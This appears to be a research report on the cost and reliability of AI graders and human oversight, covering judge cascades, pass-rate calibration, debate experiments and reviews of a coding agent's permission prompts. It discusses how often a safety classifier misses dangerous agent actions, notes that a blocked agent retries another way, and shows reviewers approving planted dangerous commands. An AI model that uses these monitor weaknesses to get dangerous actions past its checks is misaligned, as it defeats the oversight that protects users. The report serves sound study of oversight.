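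Absolute scoring cost $2 to $7 for each six-month group of new models, and pairwise judging cost $55 to $105. Most of the difference comes from the number of calls. With eight new models and eight earlier ones that all solved a task, absolute scoring takes 16 calls for that task. Pairwise judging compares every new model with every earlier one and the earlier ones with each other, which makes 92 pairs and, at two calls per pair, 184 calls. Each call also contains two solutions instead of one, so the judge reads 23 times as much solution text.

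The extra money bought much better predictions. The mean squared error fell from 1.01 with absolute scoring to 0.26 with pairwise judging, which means that the typical miss was about half as large. Guessing that every new model is as capable as the average earlier one gives an error of 1.37, so absolute scoring was only slightly better than a guess. One physics question shows why. The judge gave a weak and a strong model the same score of 6, but in a direct comparison it preferred the strong model's solution in both orders, because it contained a derivation. (The derivation had a small mistake in it, which the judge missed each time.)

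Pairwise judging beat the guess by a statistically significant margin only in coding and cybersecurity. There, a tenth of the tasks was enough to beat it, at a cost of about $6, which is within the price range of absolute scoring. The method failed badly on mathematics in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared and the judges greatly underestimated them. More comparisons might not have helped, since in some settings extra tasks made the predictions worse.

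Whether it is worth paying to judge a pair of answers in both orders depends on the judge. When Li, Miao and colleagues swapped the two answers, JEV changed its verdict on 3.7% of RewardBench pairs and 11.1% of JudgeBench pairs. Averaging both orders improved JEV's accuracy by about 0.8 points and added 0.004 cents per pair. GPT-6 changed its verdict on only 1.5% of RewardBench pairs and 0.9% of JudgeBench pairs, so a second call would double a much higher price for very little benefit.

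### The average cost of a cascade

A cascade runs a cheap check on every case and an expensive check on the cases that the first one flags. If the cheap check costs $a$, the expensive check costs $b$ and the escalation rate is $e$, then

$$\text{average cost}=a+e\,b.$$

This is less than the cost of using the expensive check on everything only if $e<1-a/b$.

Yitao Li's *Who Drifted* (June 2026), a paper on monitoring AI products, reports that a call to a cheap judge costs $0.000195 and a call to a strong one costs $0.00156, eight times as much.

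| Escalation rate | Average cost per 1,000 cases | Share of the cost of strong-judging everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.195 | 12.5% |
| 10% | $0.351 | 22.5% |
| 30% | $0.663 | 42.5% |
| 60% | $1.131 | 72.5% |
| 87.5% | $1.560 | 100% |

The same arithmetic applies to the system in the paper, although it is not quite a cascade. Its purpose is to detect a decline in quality, not to correct individual verdicts, so it sends the strong judge a random sample of cases, or a growing share as evidence of a decline accumulates.

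That system has a third cost, which is checking the strong judge itself. The judge is a hosted model that its provider can change without notice, and if it becomes stricter, scores fall just as they would if the product had got worse. Li therefore has the judge regularly rescore 200 old items with fixed human labels, one for every five new cases. If its scores on those items move, the judge has changed. Sampling 30% of new cases and rescoring old items at this rate brings the total cost to about 64% of that of running the strong judge on every new case. Reducing the checks to save money can make them ineffective. With 50 old items and one rescoring per 20 new cases, the system wrongly attributed a simulated change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

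In the formula, $b$ has to be the average price of the expensive check on the cases that reach it, because those cases can cost more than average. Li, Miao and colleagues built a cascade in which JEV judged each pair in both orders and escalated it to GPT-6 whenever JEV's confidence was below 0.9. JEV escalated 31.5% of 1,610 pairs. Since JEV costs almost nothing, the formula with GPT-6's average price predicts about 32% of the cost of using GPT-6 alone. The actual figure was 41.4%. JEV escalated 65% of the JudgeBench pairs but only 25% of the RewardBench pairs, and the published ratios imply that using GPT-6 cost nearly three times as much for a JudgeBench pair as for a RewardBench pair.

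The cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone on those pairs. In a later live test on 570 harder pairs, with stricter thresholds, it matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly but escalated 74% of cases and cut the cost by only a quarter. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that cascades mainly reduce cost. When JEV was confidently wrong about a graded criterion, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, so escalating to one of them would rarely have corrected the error.

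Delay follows a different pattern, because an escalated case has to wait for both checks. In a live run on 510 pairs, the median delay was 0.18 seconds for accepted cases and 2.50 for escalated ones. Across all cases the median was 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 for GPT-6 alone, but the 95th percentile fell only from 4.49 to 4.26. The gain at the median depended on escalating fewer than half of the cases. The run escalated 46.5%, and had it escalated more than half, the median case would have waited for GPT-6, as happened in the test with 74% escalation, where the median was 1.87 seconds against 1.91 for GPT-6 alone.

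### Fixed costs and the break-even point

Before a grader's first run, someone has to write the rubric, label examples to test it and, for a cascade, choose the confidence threshold. If this work costs $F$, each run of the evaluation contains $m$ judgments, and the new method lowers the cost of a judgment from $c_0$ to $c_1$, the number of runs needed to recover the fixed cost is

$$R=\frac{F}{m\,(c_0-c_1)}.$$

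Suppose staff time costs $60 an hour, a rubric takes eight hours to write, and a person needs three minutes to grade an answer. Writing the rubric then costs $480, and labelling 100 examples costs $300. Grading by hand costs $3 per answer, while grading with GPT-6 costs less than 2 cents, even on the harder pairs. The savings cover the $780 setup cost after about 260 answers, and a single run could include that many.

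A cascade takes much longer to pay off, because the model grader it improves on is already cheap. Li, Miao and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on about 100 labelled examples from the operator's own material and checking it on others. Suppose this takes another 100 labels, or $300. In their test on the harder pairs, the cascade cost $12.50 per 1,000 pairs and GPT-6 alone cost $16.60, a saving of $4.10. At that rate, the labels pay for themselves after about 73,000 pairs, which would take 15 weekly runs of 5,000 pairs, or about three and a half months. If either judge changes before then, the operator might have to start again.

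The labels are hard to avoid, because a threshold that works on one kind of material can fail on another. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the expensive judge, a threshold chosen on 96 mixed examples gained 0.8 points on RewardBench and lost 4.8 on JudgeBench. In simulations, choosing the cheapest threshold whose measured loss stayed within two points led to a loss of more than two points on new cases 40% to 50% of the time. Requiring a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points reduced this to about 5%, and setting a separate threshold for each benchmark reduced it to under 1%. An operator may therefore need a separate set of labels for each product.

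Eight hours may also be too little time to write a good rubric. On the learners' essays in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, JEV and Luna matched the human label only 13% and 14% of the time, while trained raters matched each other 51% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the written criteria leave out. Missing conventions can't be the whole explanation, because Perplexity's Decider, another decision model, matched the human label 47% to 51% of the time with the same criteria. But if Rao and Callison-Burch are right, an operator would have to find those conventions and write them down, perhaps with sample essays for each score.

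### Accounting errors

The two September studies report JEV's price as $0.044 and $0.013 per 1,000 judgments, but they define a judgment differently. TypeSafe's price per token was the same in both. A judgment is a whole request in the first study and a single criterion in the second, where a request covers about five criteria. The second study's price is therefore $0.062 per 1,000 requests.

A cost ratio also depends on the mix of cases. An earlier version of the JEV paper reported that the cascade cost 56.8% as much as GPT-6 alone, and the current version reports 41.4%. The cascade is the same in both, but the current version adds 1,100 RewardBench pairs to the test, which reduces JudgeBench's share from 53% to 17%.

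Cost records easily miss failed and repeated requests. DeepSeek returned nothing for nine requests in Rao and Callison-Burch's main runs, and the billed total excludes them. Three of them still count as verdicts in the accuracy figures because the software recorded failures as "criterion not met". Nine requests in 5,003 hardly matter, but missing usage records can make a cost estimate much less certain. Li, Miao and colleagues allowed up to three attempts per request and added a cautious estimate wherever a provider had not reported usage. As a result, their price for Qwen3.6 ranged from $3.17 to $8.47 per 1,000 judgments. On JudgeBench, a cascade from JEV to GPT-5.4 cost between 74% and 124% as much as GPT-5.4 alone, so it is unclear whether the cascade saved money.

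Caching affects price estimates, which are too high if they ignore discounts for reused input and too low if they ignore the charge for storing it. Testing software may also cache whole responses and return them when a request is repeated. Twelve of Luna's verdicts were cached responses, and Rao and Callison-Burch counted them at their original price. Counting them as free would have made new judgments look cheaper than they are.

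Assumed token counts also weaken price estimates. Yitao Li priced the strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, by assuming 600 input tokens and 30 output tokens per call. The JEV study recorded about half a cent per judgment for the same model at low reasoning effort, three times Li's estimate. Its inputs were probably longer, but reasoning tokens, which providers charge as output, probably explain more of the difference.

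Total running time is a bad measure of delay when requests run in parallel. JEV processed all 1,021 texts in 29 seconds, or 0.028 seconds per text, but it had eight requests in progress at a time. In a separate test, the median request took 0.18 to 0.20 seconds, which is closer to the delay for a user waiting for one verdict. Parallel requests also distort comparisons between judges. On most of the material, Rao and Callison-Burch sent 16 requests at a time to Luna, 20 to Gemini and 32 to DeepSeek, so the published ratios understate JEV's speed advantage. The Decider's running time mostly reflects Perplexity's limit of ten requests per second. At that rate, 1,021 requests take at least 102 seconds however fast the model is.

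## What a grader's mistakes cost

The price of a verdict leaves out the damage that wrong verdicts do, which can be much larger. To include it, let $\pi$ be the base rate, $f$ the false positive rate and $m$ the false negative rate. Let $L_f$ and $L_m$ be the average harm, in dollars, from one false positive and one false negative. The expected cost of checking one case is then

$$c+d+h+(1-\pi)\,f\,L_f+\pi\,m\,L_m,$$

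where $c$, $d$ and $h$ are the average costs of computation, delay and human time. The time someone spends on a false alarm can go under $h$ or under $L_f$, but not both.

### A million actions

Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions, 100 of them dangerous, and a check screens each one with a false positive rate of 0.4% and a false negative rate of 17%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports these rates for a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. The check would wrongly flag about 4,000 safe actions and catch 83 dangerous ones, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct. It would miss the other 17 dangerous actions.

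The base rate here is illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Base rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 2 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

When dangerous actions are rare, catching more of them barely raises the share of alarms that are real. If 1 in 10,000 actions is dangerous, a check that caught all 100 dangerous actions would raise that share to only 2.4%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 4%.

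The cost of a false alarm depends on how the system handles it. If a person paid $60 an hour spends three minutes reviewing each of the 4,083 alarms, the reviews take 204 hours and cost about $12,250, or $148 per dangerous action caught. In Anthropic's system, a blocked agent usually just tries another way to do the task. At one five-cent retry each, 4,000 false alarms would cost $200.

The 17 misses are the least certain part of the calculation. The 17% rate comes from only 52 dangerous actions, about nine of which got through, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. If a miss does $10,000 of damage on average, the expected loss is $170,000, with a range of roughly $90,000 to $300,000.

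### When the cheaper check costs more

A cheap check costs more overall than an expensive one if its extra mistakes do more harm than its lower price saves. Li, Miao and colleagues measured a cost of $12.18 per 1,000 judgments for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, checking a million actions costs $12,182 with one model call per action and $85,274 with seven, about $73,000 more. Suppose that a single call has the error rates above and that seven calls halve both.

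If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, the seven-call check prevents about 2,000 false alarms and 8.5 misses. If each false alarm takes three minutes to review, preventing them saves $6,000. Preventing the misses has to save the other $67,000 of the check's extra cost, so the one-call check is more expensive overall if a miss does more than about $7,900 of damage. The threshold falls to about $790 if 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, and to $79 if 1 in 100 is.

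Delay can matter more than the price of the calls. The median GPT-6 call took 1.89 seconds, so six more calls in sequence add about 11 seconds per action, or 3,150 hours over a million actions. If someone who earns $60 an hour waits through all of it, the delay costs $189,000 and the threshold rises from $7,900 to about $30,000. If the agent runs overnight and nobody is waiting, the delay may cost nothing.

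The extra calls are easy to justify when the grader is very cheap. At the price of the decision model JEV, making seven calls instead of one adds only $264 per million actions. Preventing 2,000 false alarms, as the extra calls do, would save many times that amount.

All this assumes that seven calls halve the errors. If seven graders each missed 17% of dangerous actions independently, a majority vote would miss only 1.9%. But *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that correlated errors can leave a panel with a small effective number of votes. Seven votes whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 carry as much information as $7/(1+6\times0.5)=1.75$ independent votes, by the usual formula from survey statistics.

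In the programming experiments by Elasky and colleagues, full debate with the larger Qwen pair was worth paying for if a wrong verdict cost more than about 45 cents. With gpt-oss, full debate did not reduce errors, so it would not have been worth paying for however much a wrong verdict cost.

### Which comments are worth making

OpenAI applies similar reasoning to single comments from its automated code reviewer. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say they want findings that maximise

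$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{human verification}}-P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}.$$

The first term is the chance that the comment is right, multiplied by what acting on it saves. The second is the cost of having a person check the comment, which the operator pays whether or not the comment is right. The third is the chance that the comment is wrong, multiplied by the further damage a false alarm does, for example when a developer needlessly changes working code or starts ignoring the tool.

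If $S$ is the saving, $V$ the cost of verification and $F$ the damage from a false alarm, a comment is worth making when

$$P(\text{correct})>\frac{V+F}{S+F}.$$

Suppose verifying a comment takes five minutes and costs $5, and a false alarm does another $10 of damage. A comment about a bug that would cost $100 is worth making if it has at least a 14% chance of being right. A comment about a typo that would cost $2 loses money even if it is certain to be right. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about correct comments about style.

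$P(\text{correct})$ is the share of alarms that are real, so it depends on the base rate. In the million-action example, it is about 2%. If verifying an alarm costs $3 and false alarms do no other damage, verification is worthwhile only if a catch saves at least $148, the same figure as before.

The formula values each comment separately, so a missed bug counts only as a saving that the reviewer did not make. Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat more misses in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They call their balance an opinionated guess, publish no dollar values for the terms, and let users adjust how readily the reviewer comments. For graders used in training, they recommend the opposite balance, catching as many errors as possible, because nobody has to read the false alarms and they therefore do little harm.

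### Correcting a measured pass rate

Mistakes have a different cost when a grader measures how good a system is. No single verdict matters much, but the errors can bias the average. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the example of a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. The first figure is its sensitivity, $q_1$, and the second its specificity, $q_0$. (A correct answer counts as the "positive" here, so a sensitivity of 90% means that the grader wrongly flags 10% of acceptable answers.) If the true share of correct answers is $\theta$, the grader on average reports a pass rate of

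$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

A system that is right 50% of the time gets a pass rate of 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 84%. The pass rate overstates the accuracy of weak systems and understates that of strong ones, and the grader's two kinds of error cancel only when $\theta$ is 75%. The pass rate also understates improvements, so a rise in true accuracy from 50% to 60% appears as a rise from 60% to 66%.

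Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

A measured pass rate of 66% becomes $(0.66+0.7-1)/0.6=60\%$, the correct value. In practice, people have to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ by labeling a calibration set that the grader also scores, and the uncertainty in these estimates carries over into the corrected pass rate. In simulations with 200 calibration labels, Lee and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals that ignored the grader's errors almost never did.

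The same adjustment works for a release rule. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of answers the grader flags. If the grader flags 90% of failures and 4% of good answers, a failure limit of 5% becomes a flag limit of $0.04+0.86\times0.05=8.3\%$.

When failures are very rare, the correction needs an extremely accurate estimate of the false positive rate. In the million-action example, the check flags 0.408% of actions. With the right error rates, the formula recovers the true base rate of 1 in 10,000. But if the operator thinks the false positive rate is 0.3% when it is really 0.4%, the estimated base rate is 13 times too high, and if they think it is 0.5%, the estimate is negative. A test on 10,000 safe actions would not reliably rule out either mistake.

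### Reusing a calibration

Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased if the share of correct answers changes, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. But both can depend on which model wrote the answers, so an operator who measured them on one model's answers may not be able to reuse them for another's.

Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and model B 65%. The grader accepts 90% of A's correct answers but only 80% of B's, perhaps because B explains itself less clearly, and it rejects 90% of the incorrect answers from either model. It therefore passes 58% of A's answers and 55.5% of B's. Correcting both pass rates with the grader's error rates on A gives estimated accuracies of 60% for A and 56.9% for B, so B appears about three points worse even though it is the better model. Collecting more verdicts would only make this wrong conclusion look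 more certain.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a reversal of this kind in real data from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. Fiedler recommends checking $J=q_0+q_1-1$, the denominator of the correction. $J$ is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information, and calibration errors grow by a factor of $1/J$. On biology questions, the grader Gemma 4 31B had a $J$ of 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B, where calibration errors would grow more than fivefold. In Fiedler's simulations, when $J$ differed enough between two models, the corrected comparison was worse than the raw one.

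Fiedler therefore advises reporting $J$ for each model, and the difference between models, with confidence intervals. This requires some human labels for every model, so sharing a calibration saves the operator less than hoped.

### Using the labels twice

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses human labels only to estimate the grader's error rates. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also uses them as direct evidence of how often the system is right. It takes the grader's pass rate on a large set of cases and adds the average difference between human and grader verdicts on a small random subset. If the grader passes 60% of 10,000 answers, and on 200 of them it passes 62% while people pass 53%, the estimate is 60 + (53 − 62) = 51%. A tuned version, PPI++, gives the grader less weight when its verdicts are less informative.

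Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, and that PPI++ does as well as any method can under their assumptions. The table applies their formulas to the grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, assuming that half the answers are correct and grader verdicts are unlimited.

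| Method | 95% margin of error with 200 human labels | Human labels needed for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points | 384 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±8.9 points | 640 |
| PPI | ±6.0 points | 292 |
| PPI++ | ±5.5 points | 240 |

With the Rogan–Gladen correction, an operator would do better to ignore this grader and average the human labels. Lee and colleagues derived that, for a grader equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, the correction helps only if the grader is right more than 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where half of the answers are correct. They tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two replies is better. None was good enough to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, which is easier to judge, even GPT-4.1 mini was good enough.

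PPI corrects the grader's score by the average difference between people's labels and the grader's, which changes with the system's accuracy. In this example, the grader's score is 10 points too high for a system that is 50% accurate but two points too low for one that is 80% accurate. Subtracting 10 points from the second system's score of 78% would give an estimate of 68%. PPI therefore needs new human labels from the cases being measured, while the Rogan–Gladen correction can use old ones if the grader's error rates have not changed.

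### The factor-of-two limit

At $3 per human label, using PPI++ instead of human labels alone saves $432 in the example, and 10,000 GPT-6 verdicts would cost about $122. A better grader would save more, but there is a limit. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that a grader can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

$$\tau=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

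where $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true ones. For the grader in the table, $\rho^2$ is 0.375 and $\tau$ is 1.6. They then showed that if the grader's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers, and at least half the time, $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half. The grader can then at best halve the number of human labels, however many verdicts the operator buys.

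The proof assumes pass-or-fail verdicts, an unbiased estimate and human labels on a random sample of cases. Its most important assumption is that the grader is no better at judging than the model is at answering. Dorner and colleagues were considering new frontier models, which may be better than any available grader. If the grader makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. A grader could have this advantage when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when it is evaluating a cheap, weaker model.

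In their experiments, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the savings from pass-or-fail verdicts exceeded a factor of two only when the best models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies, the savings with GPT-4 as the grader stayed below two for every model. Using the grader's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat, with savings slightly above two when Llama 3.1 405B graded Llama 3 70B.

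A grader that often agrees with people may not save any labels. If 90% of answers are correct, a grader that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time and saves none. The classifier in the million-action example classifies 99.6% of the actions correctly, but dangerous actions are so rare that $\rho^2$ is only 0.017. With random sampling, it would reduce the number of labels needed to estimate the base rate by less than 2%.

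A grader can also be useful without agreeing closely with people, according to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which calculates how many human ratings an evaluation needs. A grader that marks every essay exactly two points too low never matches the human score, but its scores correlate perfectly with the human scores, and a few human labels are enough to reveal the two-point difference.

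### Splitting a budget between cheap and expensive raters

The limit concerns only the number of human labels. An operator with a fixed budget also has to decide how many to buy. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, calculate the best share of cases to send to an expensive rater when a cheap one scores them all. Let the cheap verdict cost $c_g$ and the expensive one $c_h$. Let $E$ be the average squared difference between them, which for pass-or-fail verdicts is just the cheap rater's error rate, and let $V$ be the variance of the expensive verdicts. The best share is

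$$r=\sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{E}{V-E}}\qquad\text{if } E<\frac{c_h}{c_h+c_g}\,V.$$

Otherwise the cheap rater is not worth using. If 90% of answers are correct, $V$ is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$, so a rater whose verdicts count as 0 or 1 should be ignored if it is wrong more than about 9% of the time.

The grader from the table is wrong 20% of the time when half of the answers are correct. At 1.2 cents per grader verdict and $3 per human label, the best share of cases for people to label is about 13%, and the evaluation then costs 15% less than human labelling alone for the same precision. Replacing each verdict with the probability that a person would pass the answer (0.75 after a pass and 0.125 after a fail) lowers the best share to 8% and raises the saving to 31%.

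Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive a policy that sends a case to the expensive rater more often when the cheap one is likely to be wrong. To keep the estimate unbiased, a case chosen with a probability of 1 in 10 gets ten times the weight in the correction. In a comparison of GPT-4 with Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena prompts, this policy needed only about 40% of the budget required to reach the same accuracy with the expensive rater alone. But the expensive rater was Gemini 1.5 Flash, taking a majority of ten verdicts, and the cheap one was a small model trained to predict those verdicts, so the result is weak evidence about savings in human labels. On a question-answering dataset with real human labels, the policy did only slightly better than choosing cases at random, because the cheap rater's confidence did not predict its mistakes well.

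Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) divides a budget among several graders with known prices but unknown reliability. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) provides confidence intervals that stay valid whenever the operator stops. Ordinary intervals are too narrow when operators look at results as they arrive and stop once the answer seems clear.

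Choosing more informative cases may help little if the grader's bias remains. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a Llama grader had a budget of 120 queries to find the best few items by comparing pairs. Choosing more informative pairs alone raised the share of the best items it found from 50% to 51%, correcting its bias alone raised the share to 61%, and doing both raised it to 82%. A cheap grader with its bias corrected was more cost-effective than a frontier model up to a point, but the frontier model found all of the best items for about 42 cents.

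Choosing which cases to review by the grader's verdicts helps much less with rare failures that the grader misses. In the million-action example, reviewing every alarm takes 204 hours and confirms the 83 catches. The 17 misses are among the 995,917 actions that raised no alarm. Reviewing a random 1% of those would take another 498 hours and find 0.17 misses on average. Unless some other signal shows where to look, an operator has to estimate the false negative rate from dangerous actions collected elsewhere, which may be easier or harder to catch than those in live traffic.

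## Experiments that measure human reviewers' time and attention

Measured times for human review range from about eight seconds for a permission prompt to more than 12 hours for reading a book, and people don't always spend that time checking. A flat rate, such as three minutes per alarm, is convenient for estimating review time but doesn't capture this variation.

### Judging debates between people

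*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with people in every role. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. In a debate, two people who had read the story defended different answers and backed them with short quotations. In a consultancy, one person defended an answer that was right half the time, and could write twice as much per round as each debater. The judge could question the speakers and decided when to stop. Most participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team.

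| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Correct verdicts | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Characters written for the judge per round | 1,319 | 1,004 |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

Michael and colleagues say that debates were 68% of the length of consultancies, but that figure compares the number of rounds, and debaters wrote more per round. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the average characters per round gives about 3,600 characters per debate and 4,000 per consultancy, so the judge of a debate had only about 11% less to read. Neither ratio measures time. Judges also wrote comments and updated their probabilities in every round, so having fewer rounds probably reduced their effort by more than 11%.

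The scoring rule put a price on rounds. A judge who gave the correct answer a probability of $p$ after asking for $t$ more rounds scored

$$S=\log_2 p-0.05\,t.$$

A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1, which is better than the average score for judges of consultancies. The penalty for rounds explains little of this gap, because it lowered the average consultancy score by at most about 0.2 points, far less than judges lost by being confident and wrong.

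The charge was small and judges were paid by the hour, yet they often stopped too soon. In a third of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round or right after a change of mind, before the other side could reply. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. Michael and colleagues suggest that the time and effort of judging another round may also have discouraged judges from continuing, which their scoring rule did not account for.

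The consultancies began months after the debates and involved a somewhat different group of people, but the difference in accuracy remained barely significant after adjusting for who was judging. When GPT-4 took the speakers' roles, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, no detectable difference. A member of the team later said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that models were not yet very good at debating or judging, so making debate work would probably take a lot of human feedback.

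### Checking summaries of summaries

Recursive supervision aims to keep each human task small, however large the whole job is. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried this at OpenAI on novels that averaged over 100,000 words. A model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. People trained it by writing summaries or by choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text it was made from, which was a passage of the book at the lowest level and other summaries at every level above.

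Labellers took more than 12 hours on average to read a whole book, and over an hour more to write a summary. A single task in the tree generally took 10 to 15 minutes, whether the labeller wrote one summary or compared three pairs. Tasks took a similar time at all levels of the tree, so the time needed for one human judgment hardly depended on how much of the book it covered. Wu and colleagues put the time saving at more than a factor of 50.

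That factor compares one task with one book. Labellers needed about 2.5 minutes to read a bottom-level passage, so a book that takes 12 hours to read contains nearly 290 passages. Comparing one pair of summaries would add 1.5 minutes per passage, bringing the total to about 19 hours before anyone looked at the higher levels. Checking the whole tree therefore takes longer than reading the book. Labellers save time by checking a sample of the tasks and relying on the model to generalise to the rest. This worked fairly well, as models trained only on the first branch of each tree summarised whole books about as well as models trained on the full tree.

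Local checks also miss errors carried up from lower levels. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote "her hand in marriage". A labeller at the next level sees the summary but not the novel, so they cannot notice the mistake. Ratings of whole-book summaries were significantly lower than ratings at any single step because errors from every level had accumulated.

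The ratings at each step of recursive review will make the final product look better than it is unless people who have read the source material also check it. For this check, Wu and colleagues assigned two labellers to each of 40 new books, which comes to about 1,040 hours at 13 hours per reader. An operator who uses recursive review has to pay for some checks of this kind.

### Criticising a criticism

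Another kind of recursion has people critique earlier critiques. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) asked 32 graduates to work on multiple-choice questions at several levels. At the first level, people answered the question. At the second, someone read two answers with their reasoning, criticised them and gave a verdict. At the third, someone read two critiques as well as the answers, and so on.

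The table covers an English reading test and school mathematics, the two tasks that went to a third level of critique. Each had 64 questions. The whole-chain times add up all the work beneath the final verdict, which is two pieces at every lower level.

| Final step | English: % correct | Minutes for this step | Minutes for the chain | Maths: % correct | Minutes for this step | Minutes for the chain |
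|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 49.1 | 18.4 | 18 | 66.3 | 14.6 | 15 |
| Critique | 58.1 | 17.0 | 54 | 82.5 | 14.6 | 44 |
| Second-level critique | 60.9 | 15.8 | 87 | 90.6 | 15.5 | 74 |
| Third-level critique | 67.2 | 14.2 | 117 | 93.8 | 14.1 | 104 |

The final step took the same time or less, and average confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 out of 5 in English and from 3.2 to 4.0 in mathematics. Wen and colleagues conclude that judging gets easier at each level. But when people do all the work, each level beyond the first critique adds about half an hour per question.

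Some of the improvement would come from any use of that much labour. Wen and colleagues count a majority vote among seven independent answers as equal in effort to a third-level critique. That vote was right on 57.0% of the English questions and 85.9% of the mathematics questions, and the third level clearly beat it. But the third level's lead over the best equal-effort vote among lower-level critiques was only 3.9 points in English and 2.6 in mathematics, or about two questions in each test.

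If a model does the lower levels, a person spends time only on the final step. Wen and colleagues tested this with two Qwen models on harder questions. People took 15 to 25 minutes per question at every level, so extra levels required more model calls but little or no extra human time.

They did not reliably improve accuracy either. Going from the second level to the third lowered human accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and task. On English questions with the smaller model, accuracy fell from 67.2% to 64.1% while confidence rose slightly, so an operator could not have used reviewers' confidence to decide when to stop. The larger model's own first answers in English were right 65.6% of the time. People who spent about 17 minutes criticising a pair of them reached 67.2%, a small improvement for that much time.

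The timings are imprecise. Annotators had a nominal limit of 20 minutes per question, but the deadlines applied to whole packages of work, and several of the averages exceed 20 minutes. Similar times across levels may partly reflect how annotators paced themselves to meet a deadline.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Debate judges and annotators know that each case needs a decision, but people who supervise an AI agent see a long series of requests, nearly all harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on how well people review these requests. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask its user to approve commands or leave the decision to an automated check.

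Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do a coding task in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran. The automated check then judged the same commands.

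Testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automated check stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, and the rest of the table is calculated from these figures.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through (the middle column of totals). They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. Using these testers as a backup to review everything the check allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

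Testers' attention also declined as prompts accumulated, though each prompt still interrupted them. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

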